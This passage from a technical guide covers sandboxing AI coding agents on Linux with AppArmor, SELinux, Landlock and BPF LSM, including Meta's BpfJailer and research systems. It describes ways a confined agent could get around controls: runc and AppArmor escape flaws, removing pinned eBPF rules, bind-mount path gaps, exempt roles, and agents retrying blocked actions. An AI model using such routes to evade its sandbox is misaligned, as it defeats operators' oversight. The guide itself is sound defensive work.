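**Mounting, debugging and signals.** The profile would refuse all mounts even without the `deny` line, because no rule permits them. The explicit `deny` also overrides any permission that a shared file brings in. AppArmor does not normally log explicit denials, so the line adds `audit`. In a standard Docker container, the seccomp filter blocks the call first, so the line matters only if someone later loosens the filter and adds CAP_SYS_ADMIN. If an agent needs one particular mount, a narrow rule can specify its filesystem type, options, source and destination.

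The `ptrace` line lets the agent debug programs that run under its own profile. Both sides of a trace need permission, so the agent cannot inspect a program that runs without a profile. The `signal` line lets runc, which Docker uses to create containers, stop this container on systems where runc has its own profile.

**Network.** `network inet stream` permits stream sockets over IPv4, which in practice means TCP. It rules out UDP, IPv6 and raw sockets. Excluding UDP is useful on hosts whose kernels predate Landlock's UDP rules, but it also breaks ordinary name lookups, so the operator should put the mirror's name in `/etc/hosts`. The rule doesn't limit which servers the agent can reach. Debian's *apparmor.d* manual for version 4.1.7 lists network rules among the features that Debian does not support yet, so an operator there shouldn't rely on this rule.

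### When the agent starts another program

The letters before `x` determine which profile a new program gets. With `ix`, the program inherits the current profile. With `px`, it switches to a profile written for that program, and the kernel refuses to start it if there is none. `cx` does the same with a profile nested inside the current one. `ux` starts the program with no profile at all, and AppArmor's manual says a profile that uses it "provides negligible security". The combined mode `pux` tries `px` and falls back to `ux`, so a program whose profile is missing runs unconfined instead of being blocked.

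The Python profile uses `ix` everywhere, so the agent can compile a program in `/workspace` and run it, but the program has the same limits as the shell that started it.

Separate containers for installing and testing, each with its own profile, are more reliable than a single container where a nested profile gives only pip network access. A rule for the file `/usr/local/bin/pip` does not match `python -m pip`, which starts Python and loads pip as a module. With the nested profile, a package's installation script would also run with pip's permissions.

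Changing profiles also conflicts with `no_new_privs`, the flag that a seccomp launcher sets. Once a process has the flag, AppArmor allows a change only if it can verify that the new profile permits no more than the old one. `ix` keeps the current profile, so it works with the launchers in the previous section.

### What the log shows

If the agent writes to `/workspace/app.py`, a file rule permits the request and the log stays empty. If it tries to edit `/etc/pip.conf`, the program reports "Permission denied" and the kernel logs an entry like this one, after a time stamp:

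```
apparmor="DENIED" operation="open" class="file" profile="agent-python"
name="/etc/pip.conf" pid=4121 comm="pip" requested_mask="wc"
denied_mask="wc" fsuid=0 ouid=0
```

`requested_mask` lists the permissions the program asked for, here writing and creating. `fsuid=0` identifies the process as root, and `ouid=0` identifies the file's owner. `comm` gives the process's name, but this is only a hint because the process can change it.

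A test that opens a UDP socket produces a different entry:

```
apparmor="DENIED" operation="create" class="net" profile="agent-python"
pid=4130 comm="python3" family="inet" sock_type="dgram" protocol=0
requested_mask="create" denied_mask="create"
```

Some refusals are harder to interpret from the log. If `/workspace` belonged to the container's root, the operator could leave `dac_override` out of the profile. The attempt on `/etc/pip.conf` would then fail at the earlier capability check, and the log entry would show the capability instead of the file.

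### From logging to enforcement

In complain mode, AppArmor's logging-only setting, the kernel allows actions that no rule permits and logs them with the tag `ALLOWED` instead of `DENIED`.

1. Add `flags=(complain)` to the line that names the profile, save the file under `/etc/apparmor.d`, and load it with `apparmor_parser -r`.
2. Run tasks that resemble the agent's real work, including a fresh installation, a build, the full test suite and a few tasks that fail. An agent behaves differently when something goes wrong, as the pip example showed.
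3. Read the `ALLOWED` entries. A busy kernel log can drop messages, so a host under load should run the audit daemon, which writes them to a file.
4. For each entry, decide between adding a rule and changing the setup so that the agent no longer needs the access.
5. Remove the flag, reload the profile and run the same tasks again. Reloading also changes the rules for processes that are already running under the profile.

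Step 4 takes judgement. Installing pytest, a testing tool, writes a small command file to `/usr/local/bin`. A rule that permits this would also let the agent replace `python` if it is in the same directory. It is safer to have pip install into a virtual environment, a self-contained package directory, inside `/workspace`. During the trial, pip will probably also use a cache under `/root`, and moving the cache is better than allowing access to that directory.

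SUSE's documentation distinguishes stand-alone profiling, for programs that run briefly, from systemic profiling, which can continue for days or weeks and across restarts. Systemic profiling fits an agent service better. SUSE's procedure drafts the profile with `aa-genprof` and `aa-autodep` before the learning begins.

Some operations still fail in complain mode, which can mislead a reviewer. According to AppArmor's manual, these include operations blocked by explicit `deny` rules or ordinary file permissions, and operations on objects whose complete path AppArmor cannot work out. Datadog's sample profile handles incomplete paths with the `attach_disconnected` flag, but the manual calls that flag unsafe because it can let a process reach objects it should not. An operator who sees errors from incomplete paths should first try a variant, `attach_disconnected.path=`, which puts the affected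 objects under a directory the operator chooses.

A container in complain mode has less protection than a default one, because the trial profile replaces `docker-default`. The trial should use harmless tasks on a machine without real credentials.

### Why a record of past behaviour makes a poor profile

Tools can turn a log directly into a profile. This works reasonably well for a web server, which does the same few things repeatedly, but a coding agent's next task may need programs and files that none of its earlier tasks used.

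If every recorded task used pure-Python packages, a profile that lists exactly what the agent ran will have no entry for the C compiler, and the next package that needs compiling will fail. If the tool widens the entries to all of `/usr/bin`, the compiler will work, but so will every other program in the directory. How far to widen each rule depends on what the operator wants the agent to do, which the log does not record. The log also includes the agent's mistakes, so if the agent read a credentials file during the trial, the learned profile will let it do so again.

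It seems better to write the outer boundary by hand and use the log to find what the author forgot. The Python profile permits everything inside `/workspace`, so it doesn't depend on particular file names. The operator deliberately chose its strict parts, such as the lack of write permission for `/etc`.

vArmor, an open-source tool from ByteDance, generates and manages profiles on Kubernetes. vArmor's own introduction concedes that robust deny-by-default profiles are difficult to develop for complex applications that change quickly. In its BehaviorModeling mode the tool watches a workload for a set time. vArmor's *The Policy Modes* says it collects the data with BPF and the kernel's audit system. It then builds an AppArmor profile and a seccomp profile and, according to vArmor's page on behaviour modelling, saves both in an object named `ArmorProfileModel`, or in local storage if they are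 too large.

An operator can enforce the resulting profile through another mode, DefenseInDepth, which also accepts handwritten profiles. This vArmor mode is experimental and is meant to combine learned profiles with violation logs and analysis by a language model. Some of the file names in those logs come from the agent, so a person should review any rule that the model proposes.

vArmor's project description also lists an EnhanceProtect mode, in which the operator hardens a container with built-in and custom rules instead of starting from a recording. vArmor can apply rules through AppArmor, seccomp or BPF LSM, which runs access rules written as eBPF programs. It also has a network proxy. For an agent whose tasks vary, EnhanceProtect looks more suitable than a learned profile.

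Operators can change most vArmor rules while a workload runs, but a new seccomp profile takes effect only after a restart. An enforcer added to an existing vArmor policy protects only workloads created afterwards. A long-lived sandbox could therefore run for weeks without a protection that its policy lists.

### SELinux uses labels instead of paths

SELinux, the default on Red Hat's distributions, began in 2000 as a set of kernel patches from the US National Security Agency. It controls access by label rather than by path. Processes, files and ports carry labels, and the policy defines what a process with one label may do to an object with another.

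Datadog demonstrates this with a Fedora container that has a user's home directory mounted inside it. Root in the container cannot create a file there, because the policy does not let container processes write to files with the home directory's label. When Datadog turns off labelling for the container, root can create the file.

A process in a container might have this label:

```
system_u:system_r:container_t:s0:c12,c345
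```

The part that ends in `_t` is the type, and most of the policy's rules refer to types. The last two values are categories, which keep containers apart. The runtime picks a different pair for each container from 1,024 possible categories, which gives 523,776 pairs, and labels the container's files with the same pair. A process can use a file only if its own categories include all of the file's. If a second sandbox has the pair `c12,c678`, its root user has the same type and shares `c12` but lacks `c345`. The kernel therefore refuses it access to the first sandbox's files, even if a mistake in the mounts makes them visible to the second sandbox.

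Categories do not protect `/etc/pip.conf`, however. The runtime normally gives every file in a container's root filesystem the same label, so the default policy cannot apply different rules to `/etc` and the package directories. An operator on a Red Hat system can use the read-only mount described earlier to protect the file.

Datadog recommends udica for custom rules. This tool reads a running container's configuration and writes an SELinux policy for it. The operator then loads the policy and restarts the container. SELinux also has a permissive mode, which only logs violations.

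| | AppArmor | SELinux |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed files | The new path decides which rule applies; the process needs write permission for both paths | The file keeps its label when it moves within a filesystem; a copy normally takes its label from the new directory |
| Bind mounts (one directory visible at two paths) | Each path can have different rules, so the author has to consider all of them | The label is the same at every path, but host files may need new labels before a container can use them |
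| Setup effort | One readable text file, loaded on each host | Little for the default policy; considerable for custom rules |
| Separation between sandboxes | Sandboxes with the same profile have the same permissions; separating them takes one profile per sandbox | Automatic, through categories |

In AppArmor, renaming causes the most trouble when a profile protects a directory inside a writable one. If a rule covers the contents of `/workspace/.git` but not the directory itself, renaming the directory means the rule no longer applies to its contents. The rule should use the `{,**}` pattern, which covers both the directory and its contents. With SELinux, the trouble comes from relabelling. Docker's `:Z` option gives a mounted directory the container's private label, which can lock out host programs that also use the directory.

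AppArmor is more practical than SELinux for setting limits inside one sandbox, but SELinux is better at isolating many root sandboxes on one machine from each other. Most distributions enable only one by default, so the host's operating system usually determines the choice.

### How the runtime attaches the profile

For the Python example, the operator adds `--security-opt apparmor=agent-python` to the `docker run` command. runc then configures the kernel to apply that profile when the container's first program starts. Later processes inherit the profile, and runc does the same setup for each command that someone starts with `docker exec`.

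Attachment can go wrong in several ways, and some of them leave the container running without protection.

- The name is wrong. Docker looks for the name inside the profile, not the name of the file. Datadog's printed example defines `docker-block-bin` and then asks Docker for `docker-block-etc`, so someone who copies it onto a fresh machine will get an error. The container does not start, which is the safe outcome.
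- The profile is missing after a reboot. A profile loaded by hand disappears when the machine restarts unless a startup service loads it again.
- The host has AppArmor switched off. Docker then starts the container without any profile, even if the operator named one. An agent fleet that spreads to a different kind of host can lose its protection like this.
- Someone uses `--privileged`. Docker then runs the container without a profile unless the command names one.
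- SELinux labelling is off in Docker. The standard Docker service applies labels only if the operator enables `selinux-enabled`, although some distributions do so in their own packages.
- On Kubernetes, vArmor by default ignores workloads without the label `sandbox.varmor.org/enable="true"`.

A short check catches most of these. For any process in the container, the file `/proc/<pid>/attr/current` on the host should contain `agent-python (enforce)`. The service that starts sandboxes can read this file before it gives the agent its first task, and shut the container down if the text differs.

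### The runc flaws of November 2025

That check also helps against faults in the runtime. In *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, Sarai (2025) announced three high-severity flaws in runc. Each could let an attacker bypass runc's restrictions on writing to `/proc` and break out of the container. One of them, CVE-2025-52881, could also leave a container running without its AppArmor or SELinux label. Versions 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3 fix all three.

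| Flaw | Affected versions | Default AppArmor profile | Default SELinux policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-31133 | All known | Blocks it, taken alone | Does not help |
| CVE-2025-52565 | 1.0.0-rc3 and later | Does not help | Should block it, taken alone |
| CVE-2025-52881 | All known | Cannot stop the full attack | Cannot stop the full attack |

The words "taken alone" matter because an attacker could use CVE-2025-52881 to remove the module that would otherwise block either of the first two flaws.

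All three attacks need a container that starts with specially chosen mounts, which an untrusted image or Dockerfile can supply. An agent that only runs commands in an existing container cannot use these attacks. An agent that builds and starts its own images might be able to, so its operator should treat every Dockerfile the agent writes as untrusted.

Older, simpler protections did better here. Files under `/proc` obey ordinary file permissions, so Sarai lists two precautions that work against CVE-2025-31133 and CVE-2025-52565: running as a non-root user, and using a user namespace that excludes the host's root. For CVE-2025-52881, he suggests running the whole runtime without root privileges, which blocks most of the unintended writes. The runtimes crun and youki also had similar flaws and needed their own updates.

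### The AppArmor flaws of March 2026

A different group of flaws affected AppArmor's own kernel code. In *CrackArmor*, Abbasi (2026) reported that researchers at the security company Qualys had found nine vulnerabilities in code dating back to Linux 4.11 in 2017. Qualys put the number of affected systems at over 12.6 million.

The main flaw, CVE-2026-23268, let an ordinary user on the host load, replace or remove AppArmor profiles, which only an administrator was supposed to be able to do. Other flaws in the group could crash the machine, leak kernel memory or give the user root privileges. Ubuntu's *CrackArmor* (2026) explains that on a host without containers, an attacker must trick a privileged program into acting for them, but a malicious container image could exploit the kernel flaws without such a program.

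Abbasi of Qualys writes that the flaws let users break container isolation. Ubuntu calls a container escape theoretically possible but says nobody had demonstrated one when it published its advisory. Operators need the same update in either case.

| Ubuntu release | First fixed version of the standard kernel |
|---|---|
| 25.10 | 6.17.0-19.19 |
| 24.04 | 6.8.0-106.106 |
| 22.04 | 5.15.0-173.183 |
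| 20.04 | 5.4.0-227.247 |
| 18.04 | 4.15.0-249.261 |

Ubuntu's kernels for particular cloud providers have their own version numbers. Canonical also changed the `su` and `sudo` programs to make attacks on the host harder, but it calls the kernel update the only available remedy for containers. Ubuntu's automatic updates install the new kernel without restarting the machine, so a server keeps running the old one until someone reboots it. On other distributions, operators need a kernel with the fixes Johansen lists. In *AppArmor user's please update your kernels immediately*, Johansen (2026) wrote that the only complete alternative to updating was to disable AppArmor, which would also remove the profile from every sandbox.

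After the March fixes, another set of AppArmor changes entered the mainline kernel on 26 August 2026. It repaired more memory errors, including one in how running processes pick up a replaced profile.

### Can AppArmor restrict destination addresses?

The running example also requires that the agent connect only to 10.20.0.5 on port 443. The profile language can express this. In AppArmor 5.0, two rules would replace the `network` line:

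```
network (create, getattr, setattr, getopt, setopt, shutdown) inet stream,
network (connect, send, receive) inet stream peer=(ip=10.20.0.5 port=443),
```

The language requires two rules because permissions such as `create` apply only to the agent's own socket and cannot appear in a rule that names the other side.

Enforcement depends on the kernel, which comes separately from the AppArmor tools. Ubuntu adds the necessary code to its kernels as its own patch, which is visible in a kernel branch for version 24.04 on Launchpad, Ubuntu's development site. The mainline kernel does not have this code yet. In August 2025, Johansen expected it to arrive in Linux 6.19. *History log of /linux/security/apparmor/af_inet.c* shows that the August 2026 changes only rearranged existing code in preparation, with "no functional change".

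On a kernel without the feature, the rules for one address fail open. According to AppArmor's manual, they can turn into the general rule `network inet stream`, which permits every IPv4 address and port. The agent's connections to other servers then succeed, and neither enforcement nor complain mode logs them. For a related kind of rule, the manual says the `Werror` option turns such a downgrade into a compile-time error. It makes sense to use the option here too. The surest check is to try a forbidden address from inside the sandbox.

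Ubuntu's patches have also had problems. Garcia (2026), in *[SRU][Q][PATCH 0/2] fix network mediation issues*, explained that developers had accidentally dropped part of the code from the Ubuntu 25.10 kernel. Judging by the tests in her message, the mistake blocked legitimate connections, a kind of failure that people notice.

Rules for local (UNIX) sockets have a similar history. Johansen (2025), in *[GIT PULL] AppArmor updates for 6.17-rc1*, brought support for them into the mainline kernel, years after Ubuntu began carrying it. Before that, a profile that looked strict could leave these sockets open on other distributions.

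The choice of version also depends on support, because according to the release notes, AppArmor published version 5.0 on 23 April 2026 as a short-lived bridge release but promises five years of support for 4.1. A team that runs only Ubuntu kernels could use address rules as an extra layer after testing them. Other teams should keep the plain `network inet stream` line and restrict destinations with a filter outside the profile.

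## Access rules written as eBPF programs, and keeping root from removing them

AppArmor and SELinux each have their own rule language. If the language can't express a rule, the administrator has to wait for developers to extend it, as with AppArmor's address rules. With BPF LSM, the administrator can write the check as an eBPF program, which the kernel runs at the same hooks that AppArmor and SELinux use. BPF LSM allows more kinds of rule than the other mechanisms but takes more work. It also needs protection from root, because one root process can detach a program that another has attached.

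### A rule as a program

This program stops agents from creating user namespaces:

```c
SEC("lsm/userns_create")
int BPF_PROG(agent_userns, const struct cred *cred, int ret)
{
    __u64 cgroup = bpf_get_current_cgroup_id();

    if (ret != 0)
        return ret;      /* an earlier program refused */
    if (bpf_map_lookup_elem(&agent_sandboxes, &cgroup))
        return -EPERM;   /* the caller is in a sandbox */
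    return 0;
}
```

The first line names the hook, which runs the program whenever any process on the host tries to create a user namespace. `agent_sandboxes` is a map, a table in kernel memory that eBPF programs share with the privileged process that manages them. That process adds each new sandbox's cgroup to the map. If the caller belongs to a listed cgroup, the program returns `-EPERM` and the agent sees "Operation not permitted". Returning 0 lets the operation continue to any remaining checks. A production version would also have to recognise cgroups nested inside the sandbox's own.

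A program can read the hook's arguments and the kernel structures they point to. The Linux kernel documentation's *LSM BPF Programs* (2020) gives an example for the hook that handles changes to memory permissions. The program compares the boundaries of the affected region with those of the process's heap, its area for dynamically allocated data, and blocks the change if the region lies inside the heap. The kernel's verifier checks eBPF programs before they load and uses the types of these structures to reject invalid accesses. Because most hooks pass the kernel's own objects, the agent can't swap a path or address after the check, as it could with a carelessly written seccomp supervisor.

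A rule can still fail for several reasons:

- **The module is off.** According to Kinvolk's *Extending systemd security features with eBPF* (2021), BPF LSM needs Linux 5.7 or later, built with the right options, and the module must be enabled. If it is not, a program may attach without an error and never run. The file `/sys/kernel/security/lsm` should list `bpf`.
- **The return value has the wrong meaning.** eBPF Docs' *Program type BPF_PROG_TYPE_LSM* warns that the values are reversed when a program is attached to one cgroup instead of the whole system. There, 0 refuses and 1 allows.
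- **No hook exists.** Protopopov (2026), in *Scaling BPF LSM hooks and error injection across the kernel*, notes that BPF has no security cover for many subsystems, including device drivers and parts of the network code. Developers are still filling gaps. In February, Brauner (2026) proposed three hooks that would let eBPF programs supervise namespaces of every kind.

The standard logs also record less than they do for AppArmor. A sample audit log from Linux Security Summit's *BPF LSM Audit* shows that `unshare` failed for a root process, but not which rule blocked it. The rule's author has to add that information, usually by having the rule write a record to a ring buffer that a logging program reads.

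### Watching, killing and refusing

Many security products use eBPF only to collect events. Some then react to those events, which Isovalent (2022) calls asynchronous enforcement. eBPF Vienna (2025) compares this approach with two faster ones. In asynchronous enforcement, a monitor outside the kernel receives an event and kills the process, but the harmful action has already finished. An eBPF program can send the kill signal from inside the kernel, though depending on the hook the action may still go through. An eBPF program attached to an LSM hook can instead return an error, which prevents the action.

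Delays matter a great deal if the agent is sending a credential over the network, because killing the process afterwards does not undo the leak. Refusing the action also suits coding agents better in ordinary use, because the shell keeps running and the model gets an error message it can respond to. The model may respond by trying a different route, so repeated refusals should trigger an alert.

### Why Meta built BpfJailer

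The most detailed public account of BPF LSM used on AI agents comes from Meta. Meta engineer Liam Wisehart presented the company's BpfJailer system in Tokyo on 11 December 2025. In *BpfJailer*, Wisehart (2025) explains that Meta's internal network is flat, so untrusted code runs in the same space as sensitive services. BpfJailer was first used to confine virtual machines that run AI-generated code. Meta now also uses it on AI agents and to protect certificates and database files from its own staff, including those with root access.

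The slides for the talk give short reasons for not using the existing modules. Wisehart calls SELinux slow and says Meta has eliminated it. AppArmor lacked features Meta needed and works only with paths. Landlock also lacked features, and processes have to enrol themselves. Meta also wanted checks on signed programs and a way to intercept network protocols.

Wisehart gives no measurements for the claim about SELinux, so other operators can't tell whether SELinux would be slow for them. The complaint about Landlock's features is partly out of date. Meta wanted rules for both TCP and UDP. Landlock (2025) listed rules for TCP but not UDP in September 2025, and Linux 7.2 later added the UDP rules. The objection about enrolment still holds, as the problem with `docker exec` shows.

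Meta's policy for agents had to allow most development work and support old software that wasn't written to run under restrictions. Both requirements limit how strict the rules can be. Most companies that give agents a shell will have the same problem.

Meta planned to release the key parts of BpfJailer as open source in 2026, but as of 7 October it does not appear to have done so. *One Layer of the Onion* (Lilly and Wisehart, 2026), the abstract of an October talk on the same technology, does not mention a release. gen0sec's *Jailer* is an independent imitation whose developers warn against using it in production. The claims below about BpfJailer's capacity, speed and protection are Meta's own, and outsiders cannot check them against the code.

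### How BpfJailer finds and tracks processes

Originally, a process entered a jail by contacting the BpfJailer service through a local socket. Meta built this step into its container scheduler, but found it brittle and slow for some applications. Some open-source and older programs could not be made to use it. Meta therefore added three ways to enrol a process that don't require it to contact the service: by the path of its executable, by its cgroup, or by an extended attribute, a label stored with the executable file.

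Enrolling processes by cgroup should close the `docker exec` gap, because Docker puts the new process in the container's cgroup. Enrolling them by executable path is weaker against an agent that can copy programs, unless the policy also controls what the agent may execute.

BpfJailer records a process's jail in memory that the kernel attaches to the process. When the process creates a child, BpfJailer copies the record, so the child starts in the same jail. Meta calls a group of tracked processes a pod and gives each pod a role, which is a set of rules. According to Wisehart, the service supports 10,000 pods at once, apparently on one host, with no limit on the number of processes.

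Pods can be nested up to four layers deep, and BpfJailer evaluates their roles together. On Meta's development servers, a human user gets one policy, and an agent running under that user's account gets a second, stricter policy on top of it. Ordinary permissions can't distinguish the agent from the user because both have the same user ID.

Landlock's layers can only add restrictions, but BpfJailer's roles can also contain exemptions. Wisehart gives the example of a process in the init system (the first software to run after boot) that is exempted from its container's policy. Exemptions are convenient for old software, but they make the enrolment rules part of the security boundary, because an agent that could get itself into an exempt role would lose some of its restrictions.

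### Matching paths, and the trouble with bind mounts

An eBPF program at a file hook receives a kernel object for the file. Operators prefer to write rules about paths, so BpfJailer has to reconstruct the path:

1. It starts at the file and walks up through the parent directories, collecting their names. It can handle 255 levels with names of up to 255 bytes.
2. It feeds the names into a state machine, a set of lookup tables in which each name leads to the next state.
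3. The final state gives the rule that applies.

Suppose the host keeps container files under `/containers/<id>/`, and a rule forbids writing to `/containers/*/etc/**`. After matching `containers`, the state machine accepts any identifier, then requires `etc`, and gives everything below that directory the same verdict. One rule therefore covers every container. Meta uses thousands of patterns. *Kernel-Resident Regex and Jails* (Ngai, 2025) describes compiling more general text patterns into state machines of this kind.

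Extracting and matching the names takes about 2,000 lines of eBPF code and runs into the verifier's limits on program size and memory. BpfJailer caches the result for each file and discards it after a rename or a mount change.

Bind mounts make path rules harder to enforce because they give the same directory a second path. If a rule protects `/srv/keys` and someone bind-mounts that directory at `/tmp/work`, a simple matcher won't apply the rule to the new path. BpfJailer can't reliably filter bind mounts as root creates them, because the mount hook does not supply the source directory as a kernel object. The program would have to check a path that a symbolic link could redirect.

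BpfJailer works out one standard path for each file. It chooses the oldest mount that contains the file, among those visible to the host's first process, and climbs from there to the root directory. Other rules block hard links, directory renames and mount changes that would affect protected paths.

BpfJailer treats a file as untracked if its climb up the directory tree from that file never reaches the host's root directory. This is reasonable for protecting the host's certificates, but rules about a container's own files could miss anything on a filesystem mounted only inside the container. An operator copying the design should test the rules on such a mount, or use AppArmor for those files.

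Wisehart reports no measurable slowdown on any workload or type of host, including compilation and databases, which open many files. But he also says that path matching is significantly slower than other LSM checks. Both statements can be true if file checks take up little of a program's total time. The slides include no figures or test method, so a team building something similar would need to time its own package installations and test runs.

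Blocking also doesn't help when Meta's agents need a different version of a file, as they sometimes do with certificates made for the jail. Meta uses a mount namespace and bind mounts to supply that version, but Wisehart warns that agents still have broad privileges and "can learn (or be taught) to escape namespaces". He would like the kernel to let an eBPF program redirect a request for one file to another. Linux does not offer this for files yet.

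### What root could do to the rules

The kernel keeps an eBPF program attached through an object called a link. It normally destroys the link, which detaches the program, when the process holding the link exits. A loader can prevent this by pinning the link, which means giving it a file name in a special filesystem, usually at `/sys/fs/bpf`. The rule then stays in force after the loader exits, but a root process that can delete the file can remove the rule.

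A sandbox that keeps root should therefore lack all of the following:

| Withhold | What root could otherwise do | How to withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy administration | Replace or unload the MAC rules | Drop CAP_MAC_ADMIN; keep policy files and the kernel's policy interface out of the container |
| eBPF loading | Detach rules, edit their maps, or load programs that spy on other processes | Drop CAP_BPF, CAP_PERFMON and CAP_SYS_ADMIN; block `bpf` with seccomp |
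| Module loading | Run kernel code that disables any check | Drop CAP_SYS_MODULE; block the module calls with seccomp |
| Access to pinned programs | Delete the files that keep rules attached | Do not mount `/sys/fs/bpf` in the container |

By default, Docker already withholds these capabilities from containers and blocks the calls. For an ordinary agent sandbox, the main danger is exceptions added later. The `--privileged` flag restores the capabilities, and someone may mount the host's `/sys` to make a monitoring tool work. An agent that can start containers through Docker's control socket can give a new container any of these privileges.

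Blocking eBPF and kernel module loading matters even to an operator who uses only AppArmor, because hostile kernel code affects every security module. Meta set out to handle the harder case of root outside the container.

### Installing the rules at boot, without a daemon

A security tool usually has a daemon, a background process that loads its eBPF programs and updates their maps. Wisehart calls the daemon a gateway to attack. An attacker who takes control of it can use its privileges to change the rules, and killing it may remove any rules it has not pinned.

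Meta builds BpfJailer into the initial filesystem that Linux uses while booting, on some machines now and eventually on all of them. A small program loads the rules, pins the eBPF programs, links and maps, and exits before the machine switches to its main filesystem. From then on, BpfJailer's own rules block all access to the pinned objects, except that a logging program may read the event buffers.

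Nobody can remove or upgrade these rules without a reboot, so a mistake in the policy stays in force until then. This is awkward for a sandbox service that adds new tools every week. Processes also can no longer enrol through the socket and have to use one of the automatic methods.

Tetragon, Isovalent's eBPF security tool, offers weaker protection. According to its documentation, the `--keep-sensors-on-exit` option keeps the pinned policy active even if the daemon crashes or is killed. The option alone doesn't stop root from deleting the pins.

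Logging still depends on a process outside the kernel. *Sending packets directly from BPF* (2026) notes that an attacker who kills Tetragon's agent can prevent it from reporting properly. The slides *UDP send kfunc via BPF netpoll* (Liu, Tardy and Wisehart, 2026) propose letting eBPF programs send events themselves, along with regular heartbeat messages when there is nothing to report. *BPF ksock* (Kourtis and Tardy, 2026) still describes the lack of a network interface for eBPF programs as a limitation this month. Until that interface exists, operators should treat a sandbox host that stops sending logs as a possible attack.

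The developers of systemd, the init system on most Linux distributions, want similar protection. *Securing BPF LSMs against tampering* (2026) reports that Brauner asked for eBPF programs that nobody can remove and whose private data nobody can alter. Version 261 of systemd, released on 19 June according to the systemd blog Pid Eins (2026), added a setting called `RestrictFileSystemAccess=`, which uses BPF LSM to allow only executables from a signed and verified filesystem. The setting could help protect the host, but a coding agent that compiles and runs its own programs could not work under it.

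Alden (2025), in *BPF signing LSM hook change rejected*, reports that Linux 6.18 added code to support signed eBPF programs, intended for users who want only approved programs to load. A signature check can keep out an attacker's program, but it does not stop someone from detaching an approved one.

### BpfJailer's four guarantees

Wisehart admits that Meta had to scale back its goals because root is hard to restrict. He lists four guarantees for a host with malicious root users, and each relies on the ones before it.

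1. **BpfJailer started on the host.** Clients refuse to connect unless the host's boot software matches known hashes. This assumes that the hardware reports the hashes honestly and that every client checks them.
2. **BpfJailer is still running.** Its rules protect the pinned programs and maps and block kernel modules. This assumes that no flaw in the kernel gives root another way to change kernel memory.
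3. **BpfJailer blocks unauthorised access to a key resource.** Only one role may use the resource. This assumes that the rules cover every route to it, including alternative paths, and that no other process can obtain the role.
4. **Only the expected service uses the resource.** BpfJailer checks the service's signature and protects its memory from debuggers. This assumes that the signing keys are safe and that the service does not misuse its access.

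Lilly and Wisehart describe an eBPF program that assigns roles to other programs as they start. It reads the role's name from a label on the executable, has the kernel verify a signature over the file's contents, and assigns the role only if the signature is valid for it.

Checking the executable's signature isn't enough, because a genuine program can do harm if it is run with unusual options or an altered configuration file. Meta's accounts differ on how far it had dealt with this in December 2025. According to the conference abstract, BpfJailer validated command-line arguments, but the slides list that work and signed configuration files as plans for 2026. The fourth guarantee was therefore probably incomplete at the time of the talk.

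Operators can rarely meet the conditions for the fourth guarantee inside an agent's sandbox, because agents constantly write and run new code. But the conditions are realistic for the services around the sandbox, such as the one that holds API keys.

### Why an agent should not load eBPF programs

Some tasks seem to call for eBPF inside a sandbox, such as tracing a slow program or developing a network tool. *KrakenGuard* (Patel, Buhl-Nielsen et al., 2026) shows that CAP_BPF, which Linux introduced as a narrower alternative to CAP_SYS_ADMIN, is still far too broad to grant for these tasks. The kernel cannot restrict CAP_BPF to one namespace, and a process that also has CAP_PERFMON can observe every other process on the machine and read arbitrary memory.

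A process with enough of these privileges can also open other programs' maps, so it could change the addresses in a firewall's list or the `agent_sandboxes` map in the example above. Patel and colleagues also describe an attack in which a malicious eBPF program alters what a Kubernetes management process reads, giving an attacker's container administrator privileges. The verifier accepts such programs because it checks that they are safe to run and will terminate, and malicious programs can meet both conditions.

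KrakenGuard puts a trusted manager between the container and the kernel. The container sends the manager a compiled eBPF program, and the manager checks it using symbolic execution, which explores each path through the program with variables in place of specific inputs. On every path, the manager compares the program's memory accesses, maps, kernel functions and return values with a policy. It loads the program only if they all comply.

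Patel and colleagues tested KrakenGuard on real network programs and known attacks. It rejected three programs that exploited verifier or kernel flaws, and policies stopped two others by leaving out the kernel functions they needed. KrakenGuard analyzed 109 paths through Katran, Meta's load balancer, in 0.98 seconds. The slowest single program took 28.3 seconds, and checking one pair of programs for interference took about a minute. These delays are acceptable for a program that loads once.

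KrakenGuard rejects any program it can't analyze within a time limit, because the analysis of one caching program didn't finish within a few minutes. Its models of kernel functions must match the kernel version, and an error in the manager could admit a bad program. It suits network programs best, since its easiest rules refer to packet fields. An agent that needs general tracing should get a virtual machine with its own kernel instead of CAP_BPF.

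### ClawLess: a formal policy for agents

*ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking that a policy makes sense before anything enforces it, by writing the agent's permissions in formal logic and running a solver, a program that looks for contradictions. The paper assumes that agents can carry out sophisticated attacks and will eventually turn malicious because of what they read online.

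In their model, P(e, s) is the set of permissions that scope s has on entity e, such as a file or socket. There are three scopes: the monitor, the agent, and a sandbox for scripts that the agent downloads. One basic rule is:

P(e, Sandbox) ⊆ P(e, Agent) ⊆ P(e, Monitor)

A less trusted scope may never have a permission that a more trusted one lacks. Execution needs tighter limits in the more trusted scope, because running a file hands control to whoever wrote it. Lu and colleagues therefore define the ban on execution as a permission, called NoExecute. The agent has it for every file and the sandbox does not, so external scripts have to run in the sandbox.

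The most useful rule for the Python project depends on time:

Read ∈ P(f, Agent, t) ⇒ □ ¬(Write ∈ P(s, Agent))

Here f is a sensitive file, s is an outgoing socket, and □ means "from then on". The agent can use the network normally until it reads the file at time t, after which it may not send anything through the socket. A fixed profile would have to forbid either the read or the send from the start.

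BPF LSM could enforce a rule like this by recording the read at a file hook and checking the record at the network hooks. The record should cover the whole sandbox, because one process can read a secret and pass it to another. The check must also apply to data sent over connections opened before the read.

ClawLess runs its eBPF programs as system calls begin instead of using BPF LSM, and combines them with a user-space kernel that handles most of the agent's system calls outside the host kernel. These programs face some of the same difficulties as seccomp, including arguments that point into the agent's memory and requests that go through io_uring. They also can't block a call just by returning a refusal, and the published design does not explain what stops a call after a failed check.

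The solver can show that a configuration obeys the written rules, but it does not verify the enforcement code. Lu and colleagues assume flawless trusted software, which they concede does not exist in practice. They report no measurements of speed, blocked attacks or completed tasks, so ClawLess remains an untested proposal, though its time-dependent rule is worth adopting.

### Choosing among the four mechanisms

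For most teams, AppArmor or SELinux is the best starting point, depending on the host's distribution. Landlock adds limits for individual commands. BPF LSM is worth the extra work when a rule depends on something the others cannot express, such as earlier actions or which sandbox a process is in. A host can use BPF LSM alongside the other modules.

| | AppArmor | SELinux | Landlock | BPF LSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
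| Who sets the rules | Host administrator | Host administrator, usually through the distribution's policy | The launcher, without root | A privileged program on the host |
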